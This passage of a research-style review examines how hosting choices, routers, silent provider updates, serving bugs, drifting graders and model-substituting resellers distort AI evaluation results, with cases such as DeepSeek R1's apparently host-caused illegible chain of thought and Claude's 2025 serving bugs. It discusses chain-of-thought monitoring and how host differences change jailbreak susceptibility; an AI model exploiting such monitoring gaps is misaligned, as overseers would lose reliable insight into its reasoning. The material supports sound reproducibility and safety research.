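In November, *ASCENT* (2026), a study of models that handle long texts, used commit dbe7ae300a54 of the same repository, a different commit from the one that added the old safetensors file. This suggests that the repository has changed since then, but the commit identifier alone doesn't show that the weights are correct.

Many studies could have used the bad 2.8B files, but it is hard to tell which did. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) examined models from 70M to 12B at all 154 checkpoints and found that abilities tend to appear after about the same amount of text at every size. A cloned 2.8B model would have shown its abilities from step 0, which would have stood out. If the study included that size, it probably used the shards or an uncorrupted file.

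*The Garden of Forking Paths* (2024) could have the opposite error. It tracked how weights change during training in standard and deduplicated Pythia models and found similar behaviour in both. If a 2.8B pair came from the shards, the similarity at that size was guaranteed. The finding would then depend on the other sizes, whose files are not known to have this fault.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how models learn to handle words with several meanings, tested Pythia models from 14M to 12B at 20 checkpoints, and the 14M model at all 154. It says they were all trained on the same data, but if it used the plain-named repository, the 14M model available at the time had been trained on different data. The 14M learning curve would still be valid, but comparisons with larger models or other seeds would also reflect the effect of deduplication. The study analysed individual attention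 heads over training only at 14M and 410M, so the 2.8B fault could not have affected that analysis.

Of all these studies, only *PolyPythias* has archived results that identify the wrong files. Nobody has shown that the cloned 2.8B checkpoints made a published conclusion wrong. The simplest way to look for such an error would be to plot each exposed study's 2.8B results against training step. A line that is flat from the first checkpoint would reveal that the study used the single files. Detecting the shards would require the original downloads or a record of their hashes.

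## Open-weight models run by outside hosts

Researchers who download checkpoints can compare their hashes, which is how Xun caught the cloned Pythia files. But the largest open models need more hardware than most research groups own, so many researchers pay a hosting company to run the model. They never receive the files, so they have to trust the host's description of them. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) counted 29 such companies on the AI Ping platform in late 2025, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. It argues that customers are using a service specific to one host at one time, so the model's name doesn't identify that service. The study compared the hosts' prices, speeds and technical compatibility, but not the quality of their answers.

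### How a router passes on a request

A router gives customers a single address through which they can reach many hosts. OpenRouter is the one involved in most of the cases below. When a request names a model but no host, the current rules in OpenRouter's *Provider routing* work roughly like this:

1. OpenRouter rules out hosts that can't serve the request, for example because they don't support answers of the length the customer asked for.
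2. It compares the rest on recent measurements of price, speed, spare capacity, failures, and whether their tool calls (the structured commands a model uses to operate other software) are well formed.
3. It draws one host at random, with most of the probability going to the hosts that did best in the comparison.
4. If that host fails, it draws again from those that remain.
5. It sends later messages in the same conversation to the same host for as long as that host keeps the earlier text in its cache.

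Step 3 is random, but the odds keep changing. When a host slows down or runs out of capacity, its share of the traffic falls within minutes. OpenRouter's earlier rule set aside hosts with recent outages and chose among the cheapest of the others with probability proportional to 1/price². In OpenRouter's own example, a host charging $1 per million tokens was about nine times as likely to get a request as one charging $3. If those were the only two hosts, the cheaper one's share would fall from 90% to 50% when the other cut its price to $1. The rule also favoured any host that compressed a model to save money and lowered its price as a result.

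Published logs from the DeepSeek R1 case described below include runs of another model, QwQ-32B, in which the mix of hosts changed greatly under the same configuration. Requests split 90 to 10 between Nebius and DeepInfra in one run and 15 to 85 in another. A shift that large between a baseline and a treatment could create a false effect, as with the hypothetical endpoints A and B.

Step 5 complicates tests that use long conversations, such as gradual attempts to talk a model into misbehaving. A faulty host may produce every turn of one conversation and none of the next, so the turns are not independent samples of the hosts.

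### What a host can change

A host can store the weights at lower precision than the developer published. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that some hosts, notably those reached through OpenRouter, may do this without explicitly disclosing it. The site's operators tried to avoid heavily compressed models but could not always see or control what the hosts ran.

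Hosts can also use an outdated chat template. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* advises people running Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 to use a copy whose template was updated after a particular commit. A host that downloaded the model before then and never refreshed its files would still be serving it with the old template under the same model name.

Wrong sampling settings are another common problem. Moonshot AI traced many complaints about odd benchmark scores for one of its models to wrong settings, according to its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. It then made its own service enforce a temperature of 1.0 and a top_p of 0.95 when the model reasons before answering. Researchers who choose the right settings may still not get them, because OpenRouter can by default send a request to a host that doesn't support all the settings in the request, and the host ignores the ones it doesn't recognise. Customers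 can change this default.

Limits on output length hurt reasoning models most, because these models may write thousands of words before they answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested hosts of the open model GLM-5.2 on very hard academic questions. The hosts with the tightest limits cut the model off before it had finished reasoning, and it scored at most half as much as an unrestricted copy.

The software that runs a model can change the model's behaviour even when everything else is the same. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models in six programs on the same type of GPU, with the same precision and prompts, and always took the most likely token. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 scored 78.5% in Transformers, 73.5% in LMDeploy and 61.9% in Ollama.

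Two hidden defaults explained most of those differences. Ollama and LMDeploy each added a beginning-of-text token that the researchers had not asked for. Removing it raised LMDeploy's score by 4.7 points, nearly the whole gap, and Ollama's by 7.4. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse a token it has already written. In a separate test, turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points.

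Commercial hosts may not have these particular faults. vLLM and SGLang, a similar program, came within 0.3 points of Transformers on the same test. But on a coding test, the same model scored 20.6% in Transformers and 25.1% in vLLM. After correcting the defaults, Pape and colleagues still found differences caused by rounding, which did not consistently favour any program. When they gave this model adversarial prompts designed to get harmful answers, its vulnerability varied by 8.9 percentage points depending on the program, which is more than the improvement reported for many safety interventions.

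### Fixing the host, the price or the precision

OpenRouter customers can choose a host, set a maximum price or accept only certain precisions. Choosing a host is the most useful of these options, but if a customer lists a preferred host and that host is unavailable, other hosts may answer unless the customer disables fallback. A host may also run several endpoints for one model, such as a standard one and a faster one, and its short name can match more than one of them.

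Answers vary even within one host. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) had eight models classify sentences from British party manifestos by ideology. They repeated each classification 100 times through OpenRouter at temperature zero, which should give the same answer every time. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences received the same label all 100 times. For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within hosts. When Higton and colleagues ran models on their own hardware, the task was perfectly reproducible.

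Some of this variation may be ordinary numerical noise. A host's server often processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a model's responses can change with the batch size and with the number and version of GPUs. Responses would also vary if a host ran two different set-ups behind one address, and a customer would have trouble distinguishing this from numerical noise.

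Price is a poor guide to how closely a hosted model matches the original. In mid-2026, the most expensive OpenRouter endpoint for Llama 3.3 70B ran at 8-bit precision, while a cheaper one used the original 16 bits.

Precision is also an unreliable guide. Oliva (2026), in *Auto Exacto*, an OpenRouter article on its routing, notes that the host Novita beat some 8-bit hosts on a science test while running at 4 bits. Oliva found no measurable effect of quantization alone on tool calls and attributes most of the differences to parsers, the programs that turn a model's text into a tool call. OpenRouter has a commercial interest in defending its hosts, but no obvious reason to blame parsers in particular. OpenRouter's precision filter also has an "unknown" category, so some endpoints have no useful label.

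Pape and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses a router record its routing policy, the host and model that served each request, and whether the router could retry a request elsewhere. Researchers can then check whether an effect appears within each host separately, which would help them detect a result caused by a change in the mix of hosts. These records can't show that a host ran the model properly.

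### The illegible reasoning of DeepSeek R1

Many safety researchers hope to monitor reasoning models by reading their chain of thought, the working that a model writes before it answers. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, tested 14 models. It reported that the chains of thought of DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often lapsed into nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters, though the models returned to coherent prose for the final answer. Claude models were more legible. The chains of thought also became less legible as questions got harder, which suggested that monitoring might fail when people needed it most.

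The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist had used R1 a great deal and usually found its reasoning easy to read. The paper's examples looked to nostalgebraist like "token soup", tokens that could almost have been picked at random from the whole vocabulary (*R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, 2026). Badly configured servers produced such text in final answers as well as in reasoning.

When nostalgebraist first raised this doubt, Jose recalled that some hosts had returned legible reasoning, but that these were the ones marked as serving a quantized R1. This would suggest that the illegible text came from the more faithful copies. That inference is risky for R1 because DeepSeek originally released its weights at 8-bit precision, so an "8-bit" label can describe an uncompressed copy.

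Jose's code was public, so nostalgebraist could repeat the experiment. R1 answered the first 100 questions of GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, three times each, with the multiple-choice options removed. GPT-4o then graded the reasoning for illegibility, giving higher scores to less legible text. Jose's configuration allowed two hosts, Targon (at 8-bit precision) and Nebius, but according to the logs, every request went to Targon.

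By April 2026 neither company still offered R1 through OpenRouter, leaving only Novita and Azure. nostalgebraist first ran the experiment with both of these hosts. Azure's responses often had no final answer, apparently because the model ran out of tokens while still reasoning, so nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with Novita alone. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, Novita also served R1 at 8 bits.

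| Measure | Targon (Jose's run) | Novita (re-run) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Standard deviation | 2.14 | 0.76 |
| Samples scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No Novita sample scored above 5. Three scored exactly 5, and the problems GPT-4o cited in them were mostly repetition and awkward chemical notation. The paper had put 29.4% of R1's samples in the most illegible group. nostalgebraist could not reproduce that percentage from the published files, which gave 20.3%, but both figures are far above zero.

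#### Which host was faulty?

The difference in legibility shows that at least one host was not running R1 as DeepSeek intended, but not which one. To decide, nostalgebraist compared their accuracy. Configuration mistakes usually make a model worse at its task, so a misconfigured copy at Novita should have answered fewer questions correctly, but Novita's copy answered more. Novita could have secretly substituted a stronger model, though nostalgebraist considered that far-fetched.

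The difference in incorrect answers supports this argument more strongly than the difference in correct answers. If the roughly 300 samples from each host were independent, the 3.9-point difference in correct answers would be only about one standard error and could easily be chance. The 11.5-point difference in incorrect answers would be about three standard errors, which is fairly good evidence, although three answers to the same question are not fully independent.

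nostalgebraist also examined the questions on which Targon's reasoning had been least legible, with an average score of 7 or more. Targon's answers to these were wrong 78% of the time and Novita's 48%. This comparison probably overstates the gap, because it selects questions on which Targon had already done badly. If some of them were in that group through bad luck, Targon itself would have done better on a second attempt. The overall figures don't have this problem.

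DeepSeek's own service would have been the best reference, but it no longer offers R1. R1's weights are still public, so a group with enough hardware could run the model and compare its results with those from both hosts. The weights take up about 685 gigabytes, which is too large for a standard server with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Without that test, Targon can only be called very likely the faulty host, and nobody has identified what it did wrong.

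#### What Jose conceded

Jose called the re-run "pretty convincing" and agreed that bad hosting had contaminated the results and left some of the paper's claims without good evidence. Jose regretted relying on OpenRouter's labels instead of testing each host's accuracy, and was unsure what to do with the paper. Other readers had separately complained that the grader gave inflated scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow, but Jose thought this was a smaller problem.

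Unlike the cloned Pythia checkpoints, this fault clearly changed a published conclusion, and the paper's author agrees. The conclusion also mattered in practice, because someone deciding whether to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring could have cited R1 as evidence against it.

Jose thinks some other results may still hold. The QwQ results may depend less on the host, though Jose was not confident of this. Jose still finds it interesting that there is evidence of models making some use of illegible reasoning. In one experiment, cutting off the reasoning once it passed a threshold of illegibility reduced accuracy by 53%. In another, with 100 samples for each of 100 questions, legibility had very little overall correlation with correct answers.

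These results also need checking on a correctly configured host. If they came from a badly configured R1, a working one may use its own text differently. But the results still matter for interpreting the accuracy figures. Jose pointed out that illegible reasoning could help a model and still be less useful than legible reasoning would have been. nostalgebraist agreed, and had meant only that the gibberish was no better than legible reasoning. They suspected it was completely useless but had not tested that.

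The worry about monitoring doesn't depend entirely on R1. nostalgebraist describes the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 on the same kind of question as starting out odd but readable and soon becoming much stranger. OpenAI runs o3 itself, so a misconfigured outside host can't explain this.

### Informal reports about Claude

Closed models can also be available through more than one service, as Claude is through Anthropic, Amazon and OpenRouter. In 2026 several researchers compared results online after trying to reproduce an example that Anthropic had published. One found that Claude always answered the prompt correctly through Amazon's service but only about 70% of the time through Anthropic's own. Another found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes put a stray word such as "pigeons" before its answer when accessed through OpenRouter. This happened even with Anthropic selected as the host, but not when the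 researcher used Anthropic's service directly.

These reports concern a handful of prompts, and nobody has published a controlled study of them. One participant guessed that different types of chip were responsible, which would not require a change to the model. *The name is not the model*, a longer but also informal report, found that a Gemini model complied with 57% of harmful requests through one route and 12% through another. Studies that need a precise rate would benefit from reporting the route as well as the model.

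### Public checks of hosts

Developers and testing companies now publish comparisons of hosts. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics competition, running it 32 times on each host. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports that six hosts scored 93.3%, Microsoft's Azure 80.0%, and CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models, 36.7%. Azure had been using an old version of vLLM that ignored requests for high reasoning effort and always used medium. Microsoft fixed this, and within days Azure also scored 93.3%. A safety study that requested high effort on Azure before the fix would have tested the model at medium effort.

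New models seem to be the most exposed to hosting errors. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* calls bugs and instabilities at hosts the biggest source of evaluation errors, especially for newer models. When Epoch AI tested GLM-4.6 on 15 hosts, scores on GPQA Diamond ranged from around 80% to below 40%, according to The Decoder. Oliva also describes a wide spread between hosts for gpt-oss-120b in the first week and a narrow one a month later. A lab that rushes to publish on a new model is therefore testing it when hosts are least reliable.

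Moonshot AI built the *K2 Vendor Verifier* to test companies that host its models. In November 2025, it checked whether tool calls from Kimi K2 Thinking followed the required format. Moonshot AI's own service scored 100% and the host Parasail scored 87.1%. Moonshot AI competes with the hosts it tested, but the results also include an unmodified installation of vLLM, which is public software for running models. That installation scored 87.2%, so Parasail could have got its result by running vLLM without changes.

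The verifier has since grown to six checks. The first confirms that a host enforces the right sampling settings, and a host must pass it before moving on. The other five cover reading text in images, understanding other visual material, long mathematical reasoning, tool calls and programming. The mathematics test is meant to expose problems that short tests miss, such as quantization errors that build up over a long answer. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so repeating it before every experiment would be impractical for most researchers.

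Artificial Analysis started a broader comparison, the Endpoint Accuracy Index, in August 2026. It runs the official weights on its own machines as a reference and gives each host the same three tests: 500 tool-calling tasks, 250 hard academic questions and 25 questions about very long documents. If a host scores sₖ on test k and the reference scores rₖ, the host's index is

index = (100/3) × (s₁/r₁ + s₂/r₂ + s₃/r₃)

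A host that matches the reference has an index of 100. For gpt-oss-120b, some endpoints scored 22% on tool calling, against 37% for the reference. If such an endpoint matched the reference on the other two tests, its index would still be about 86, so the separate scores are more informative than the average. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro were statistically indistinguishable from the reference.

This is a better comparison than the one available for R1, because the reference is known. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* gives the reference's hardware, software and, for some models, the revision of the weights, so others can rebuild it. But the index covers only a few models and drops them when newer versions replace them. Each result also applies only to the date of the test, since a host could change its set-up the next day.

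All these checks measure capability, which is their larger limitation for alignment research. None tests how often a model refuses, whether it deceives its users, or whether its reasoning is legible. Such checks could miss a problem like the one with Targon's R1. A fifth of its reasoning was close to gibberish, but it gave about 90% as many correct answers as Novita's, a difference too small to detect reliably with 300 samples. Tests that compare the text of the answers are less restricted to capability, and one flagged 11 of 31 endpoints for Llama models. Researchers can also test hosts on the behaviour they plan to study. Repeating Jose's 300-sample R1 test on a second host before publication would have been enough to reveal the problem.

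## Closed models: silent updates and resold access

Anyone with enough hardware can run DeepSeek R1's published weights and find out which host is faulty. The weights of closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude aren't published, so if a model's behaviour changes, outsiders have no copy to compare it with. They usually can't tell which part of the service changed either because, as Michaelov and colleagues point out, a closed service may surround the model with hidden prompts, filters and other software, and customers see only the whole system's output.

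Four kinds of change can happen behind a closed model's name, and requesting a dated snapshot reliably prevents only one of them.

| Change | What differs | Does requesting a dated snapshot prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider points an alias to a newer snapshot | Usually the weights | Yes, if the provider keeps the snapshot fixed |
| The provider edits a system prompt, default setting or filter | What the model reads, or which answers reach the user | Not necessarily |
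| The provider's serving software has a bug | The calculation that turns weights into text | No |
| A reseller substitutes another model | Possibly everything | No, because the reseller can ignore the name |

Changes are easiest to trace when a provider points an existing alias to a new release. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, followed DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat through ten releases in 19 months. DeepSeek listed these releases in its public release notes, so researchers can work out which one they used if they recorded the date of their experiment, but not if they recorded only the alias.

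### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

The best-known study of such changes, now mainly of historical interest, is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Because the snapshots were dated, the study shows how much could change for someone using an alias when OpenAI switched the alias from the March snapshot to the June one.

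In the most quoted test, the models were asked to think step by step and decide whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Many people took the drop as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

Critics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objected that a change in behaviour is not a loss of ability. The study's own figures support them. The June version of GPT-4 called 98.7% of the numbers composite. Half of the numbers were composite, so giving that answer almost every time would by itself produce an accuracy of about 50%. The June version had also stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4.

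Chen and colleagues' second task was to count the "happy" numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. They also ran the tests without the instruction to reason. The last row of the table comes from subtracting the gains they reported for that instruction.

| Test of GPT-4 | Told to reason step by step? | March | June |
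|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | Yes | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Prime numbers | No | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Happy numbers | Yes | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Happy numbers | No | 27.0% | 32.0% |

Without the instruction to show its work, GPT-4's drop on prime numbers is 9 points instead of 33, and the June version does slightly better on happy numbers. Most of the decline therefore came from GPT-4 no longer following that instruction.

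Scoring rules exaggerated other changes. In March, GPT-3.5 tended to write "No" first and then reason to the correct conclusion that a number was prime. Chen and colleagues marked these answers wrong. Their programming test counted only code that ran without edits, and they found more formatting mistakes in the June output. The size of the drift also depends on the test. ChatLog, an earlier project they cite, recorded ChatGPT's answers over time and mostly found shifts below 5% on common benchmarks.

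The objection matters less for alignment research, which often studies behaviour for its own sake. GPT-4 also answered fewer sensitive questions and opinion-survey questions in June than in March. A paper on refusals could not have used the March rate to describe the June version, even if that version was still able to answer the questions. A researcher monitoring GPT-4's written reasoning would have found almost none in the June version.

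### Changes to prompts, settings and filters

A provider can change a product without changing the model inside it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in spring 2026. They also affected two related products, but not the API that developers call directly.

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long delays made the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
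- On 26 March, it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the program went on deleting it at every later turn. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. It removed the limits on 20 April.

Anthropic explained the first change to users in a dialog box, so it was not silent. The other two were closer to silent updates. Several weeks of testing had found no problem with the length limits, but both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 later scored 3% lower on one evaluation in a broader set.

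A researcher studying how agents explain themselves could mistake the effects of these changes for concealment. An agent that has lost its earlier reasoning may contradict it, and an agent limited to 25 words between actions may leave out something a monitor needs. Readers could check for these changes if a paper gave the version number of Claude Code and the date, but not if it named only "Claude Opus 4.6".

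Filters cause a similar problem. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own API does not. The same GPT-5 snapshot could therefore seem more cautious on Azure, even if the model itself responded identically.

### The Claude bugs of August and September 2025

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the models. It gives the share of traffic affected only for the first bug.

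| Bug | Models and dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; fix began 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September | Not given |
| Faulty choice of tokens | Haiku 3.5, 25 August–4 September; Opus 3, until 12 September; possibly Sonnet 4 | Not given |

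The first bug sent some requests to servers Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version with a much longer input limit. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic balanced traffic made the problem far more common. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the 16% peak came during one hour on 31 August.

The second bug was a wrong setting on servers that used Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers.

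The third bug affected the step that discards unlikely tokens before the software draws one. The compiler, which prepares code for the chips, had some calculations in this step run at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit. These calculations could give different results for which token was most likely, so the software sometimes discarded the best one. A fix from December 2024 had been hiding a deeper fault in the fast, approximate method used to find the most likely tokens. The fault appeared when engineers removed that fix in August 2025. A prompt could fail even though the same prompt had worked on the previous request.

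#### What the bugs mean for studies run in those weeks

As with the hypothetical endpoints A and B, the error in a measured rate is the share of requests that reached faulty servers multiplied by the difference in that rate between those servers and the rest. If 0.8% of requests reached faulty servers, the error can't exceed 0.8 percentage points. If 16% did, a fault that raised refusals on those servers from 10% to 30% would move the measured rate from 10% to 13.2%.

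These figures are averages over all users, and one research group could have been affected much more. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Routing was "sticky", so after one message went to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation usually did too. A small study of a few long conversations could therefore have had most of its data affected, or none.

Exposure also depended on the platform. Misrouting never exceeded 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, and it stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Neither of the other bugs affected outside platforms. Researchers who used Bedrock therefore had little exposure, while those who called Anthropic's API had more, even if they had requested a dated snapshot.

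Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations missed the decline that users had noticed. This suggests that average scores, including safety scores, changed little. It is also evidence that the tests were too insensitive. Anthropic interpreted it that way and has since developed tests that better separate working systems from broken ones. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, thought the real gap was a lack of ordinary software tests and criticised the plan to rely on more evaluations.

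Studies of rare or strange outputs were at greater risk than studies of averages. Someone collecting odd model outputs in the last week of August could have reported stray Chinese characters as a trait of Claude, much as Jose's paper reported gibberish as a trait of R1.

Researchers who want to exclude affected data should leave a margin around the dates, because Anthropic's own sources differ slightly. For Haiku 3.5, its incident page from the time, *Model output quality* (2025), gives 26 August to 5 September, with both dates one day later than in the postmortem. Anthropic opened the incident page in early September, about a month after the first bug began, so users had no notice for most of August.

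As part of the repair, Anthropic replaced the approximate method of finding likely tokens with an exact one, and warned that this could slightly alter results near the top_p cutoff. So even with all three bugs fixed, Claude in October was not quite the same service as in July.

### Matching a model to its safety evaluation

Developers publish safety results in system cards, and readers assume those results apply to the model they can use. In an audit published in August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall examined whether an outsider could confirm that the tested model and the available model are the same. They scored nine developers with their own APIs and seven hosting companies, using only public documents and ordinary API access.

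The developers' scorecard had 29 questions and a maximum of 37 points. Scores averaged 16.4, or 44%, and ranged from 8 (Meta) to 23 (OpenAI). Cohere scored 22, but two questions about chatbots didn't apply to it, so its percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's.

| What the developer does | Developers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Uses dated or versioned model names | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
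| Documents a snapshot that users can fix | 5 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 (partly) |
| Lets outsiders match a served model to its safety evaluation | 0 |

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports detailed safety results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but API customers request names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card doesn't specify which dated snapshot produced the results.

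Anthropic came closest. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. However, some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions with safeguards removed, so they are useful as upper limits but not as measurements of the released model.

The zero in the last row reflects a demanding standard. To pass, a developer must let outsiders verify that the weights, system prompt and filters behind an API response match those in the evaluation. A dated name in the response isn't enough, because the provider writes it. Abraham and Bucknall treat a low score as a lack of public evidence, not as evidence of misconduct. The audit therefore doesn't show that any developer served a model different from the one it tested.

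One person scored all the companies, and a co-author checked the evidence but did not score them independently. The paper gives both three and four out of nine as the number of developers that document changes in the behaviour of existing models. Errors of this size wouldn't affect the main result.

The model version is harder to identify in studies that use a chatbot website than in those that use an API. None of the seven developers that offer both disclosed which dated snapshot their chatbot was running. Independent testing can't always supply this information, because the terms of six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking or competitive use. Cohere's terms explicitly forbid benchmarking. The other five have broader clauses against building competing products, which may not apply to academic work but could discourage it.

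Replicate, a model host, identifies each version of a model by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that providers could tie an evaluation to a fixed artifact. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version it names, but a change of version would at least be visible. Abraham and Bucknall also propose that providers log every change to prompts, filters and routing, and repeat safety tests when refusals or capabilities shift past a set threshold.

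### Graders that change

Many studies use another hosted system to score the outputs of the model under test. An update to that scoring system can also change the results, even when the outputs stay the same.

This happened with Google's Perspective API, which estimates how toxic a text is. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences that its creators had scored before September 2020. By February 2023, the number of prompts classed as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49% decrease, but its counts give 46%.

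The updates also changed comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford, had stored the outputs of 37 models. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored those outputs in April 2023, about six months after HELM's release, the share classed as toxic changed for 13 models, which altered 24 places in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd, although its outputs had not changed.

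Papers on reducing toxicity were especially vulnerable because they often copied older methods' scores from earlier publications. If a new method is scored with the current scorer and the older methods were scored with a stricter old one, the new method looks better than it is. UDDIA, one such method, had a published toxicity of 33.2%, which fell to 23.6% when it was rescored a few months later. The older methods' scores fell too, and UDDIA compared less favorably with them than it had at publication.

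Partial rescoring can mislead as well. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the models' outputs but kept the old division of prompts, the models looked less toxic than when the prompts were rescored too. They recommend rescoring all the text in a comparison and recording the date. For benchmarks that keep adding models, they suggest keeping a fixed set of control texts and rescoring everything whenever the control scores change. Perspective's maintainers had warned that they could not announce every update.

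#### Language models as graders

The same reasoning applies to language models used as graders, such as the GPT-4o that scored R1's reasoning for legibility. Direct measurements of how much these graders drift are hard to find, but a small shift could matter. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful, and a grader catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It will report a harmful rate of

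0.90 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 10.8%

If an update raises the false alarm rate to 8%, the reported rate becomes 16.2%. A researcher who compared a new model's score with last year's published baseline would conclude that the new model was less safe, although the two models were equally safe.

The 2023 results for GPT-4 give some reason to expect such shifts. Between two snapshots, its answers to a yes-or-no question went from a reasonable mix to almost always the same. A grader that changed this much would be useless, but the researcher would notice quickly, whereas a change of a few percentage points would be much harder to spot.

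Language-model graders have an advantage over Perspective because researchers can often request a dated snapshot or use an open model whose files they keep. A snapshot doesn't protect against serving bugs, and it eventually becomes unavailable. Grading the baseline and the treatment together removes most of the risk, provided the grader's errors are similar for both. Saving the outputs lets others grade them again later.

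### Tests of resold models

Some researchers buy model access from unofficial resellers instead of the developer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't sell their models everywhere, and an unofficial market serves customers in places such as China. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these resellers "shadow APIs". They sell access with their own credentials and don't disclose where they send requests. The definition excludes OpenRouter, which discloses its routing.

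Zhang and colleagues identified 17 such services, whose addresses appeared in 187 papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models from each of three services, which they call A, E and H, for a total of 24 endpoints.

#### Which model was answering?

Zhang and colleagues used a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap to identify the models. It sends a fixed set of questions and finds which of 60 known models gives the most similar answers. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) matched the wrong model. Another three matched the right model but much less closely than the official service did.

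| Model the reseller claimed | Reseller | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A, E | GLM-4 9B |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5 7B |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma 2 9B |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | An older DeepSeek V3 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A, H | DeepSeek-Chat |
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A, E | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

Eleven failures are hard to explain by chance alone. When Zhang and colleagues tested the tool on endpoints they had built, it wrongly flagged those serving the claimed model 3% of the time. At that rate, we would expect fewer than one false alarm among 24 endpoints. But the test covered only three claimed models, so the tool may be less reliable for the others.

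Some of the failures are weaker evidence of substitution than others. In the last three rows, the tool matched a larger or newer relative of the claimed model. Reseller E charged $0.29 per million output tokens for Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Google charged $2.50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. E would have lost money serving the newer model unless it had a much cheaper source, so the tool may have confused two related models. Reseller A charged about seven times Google's price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which would have covered the cost of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

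The GPT-5 result is also puzzling, because the two endpoints that resembled GLM-4 9B scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. A 9-billion-parameter model is very unlikely to come that close. Qwen2.5 7B, a model of similar size, scored 3.33% when Zhang and colleagues tested it. Either the fingerprint was wrong, or the resellers sent different requests to different models.

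The evidence against reseller H's GPT-4o-mini is stronger, because the endpoint also did much worse than the official model on AIME. Qwen2.5 7B, the model apparently served instead, came within 2 points of GPT-4o-mini on GPQA's science questions, so a researcher who had checked the endpoint with GPQA alone could easily have missed the swap.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish different behaviour from model substitution. A lower score shows that an endpoint doesn't reproduce the official service, but doesn't identify the cause. They treat a match with another model as consistent with substitution, but not proof of it. They call a mismatch between the name and the fingerprint a "deceptive model claim", without claiming to know the operator's intent.

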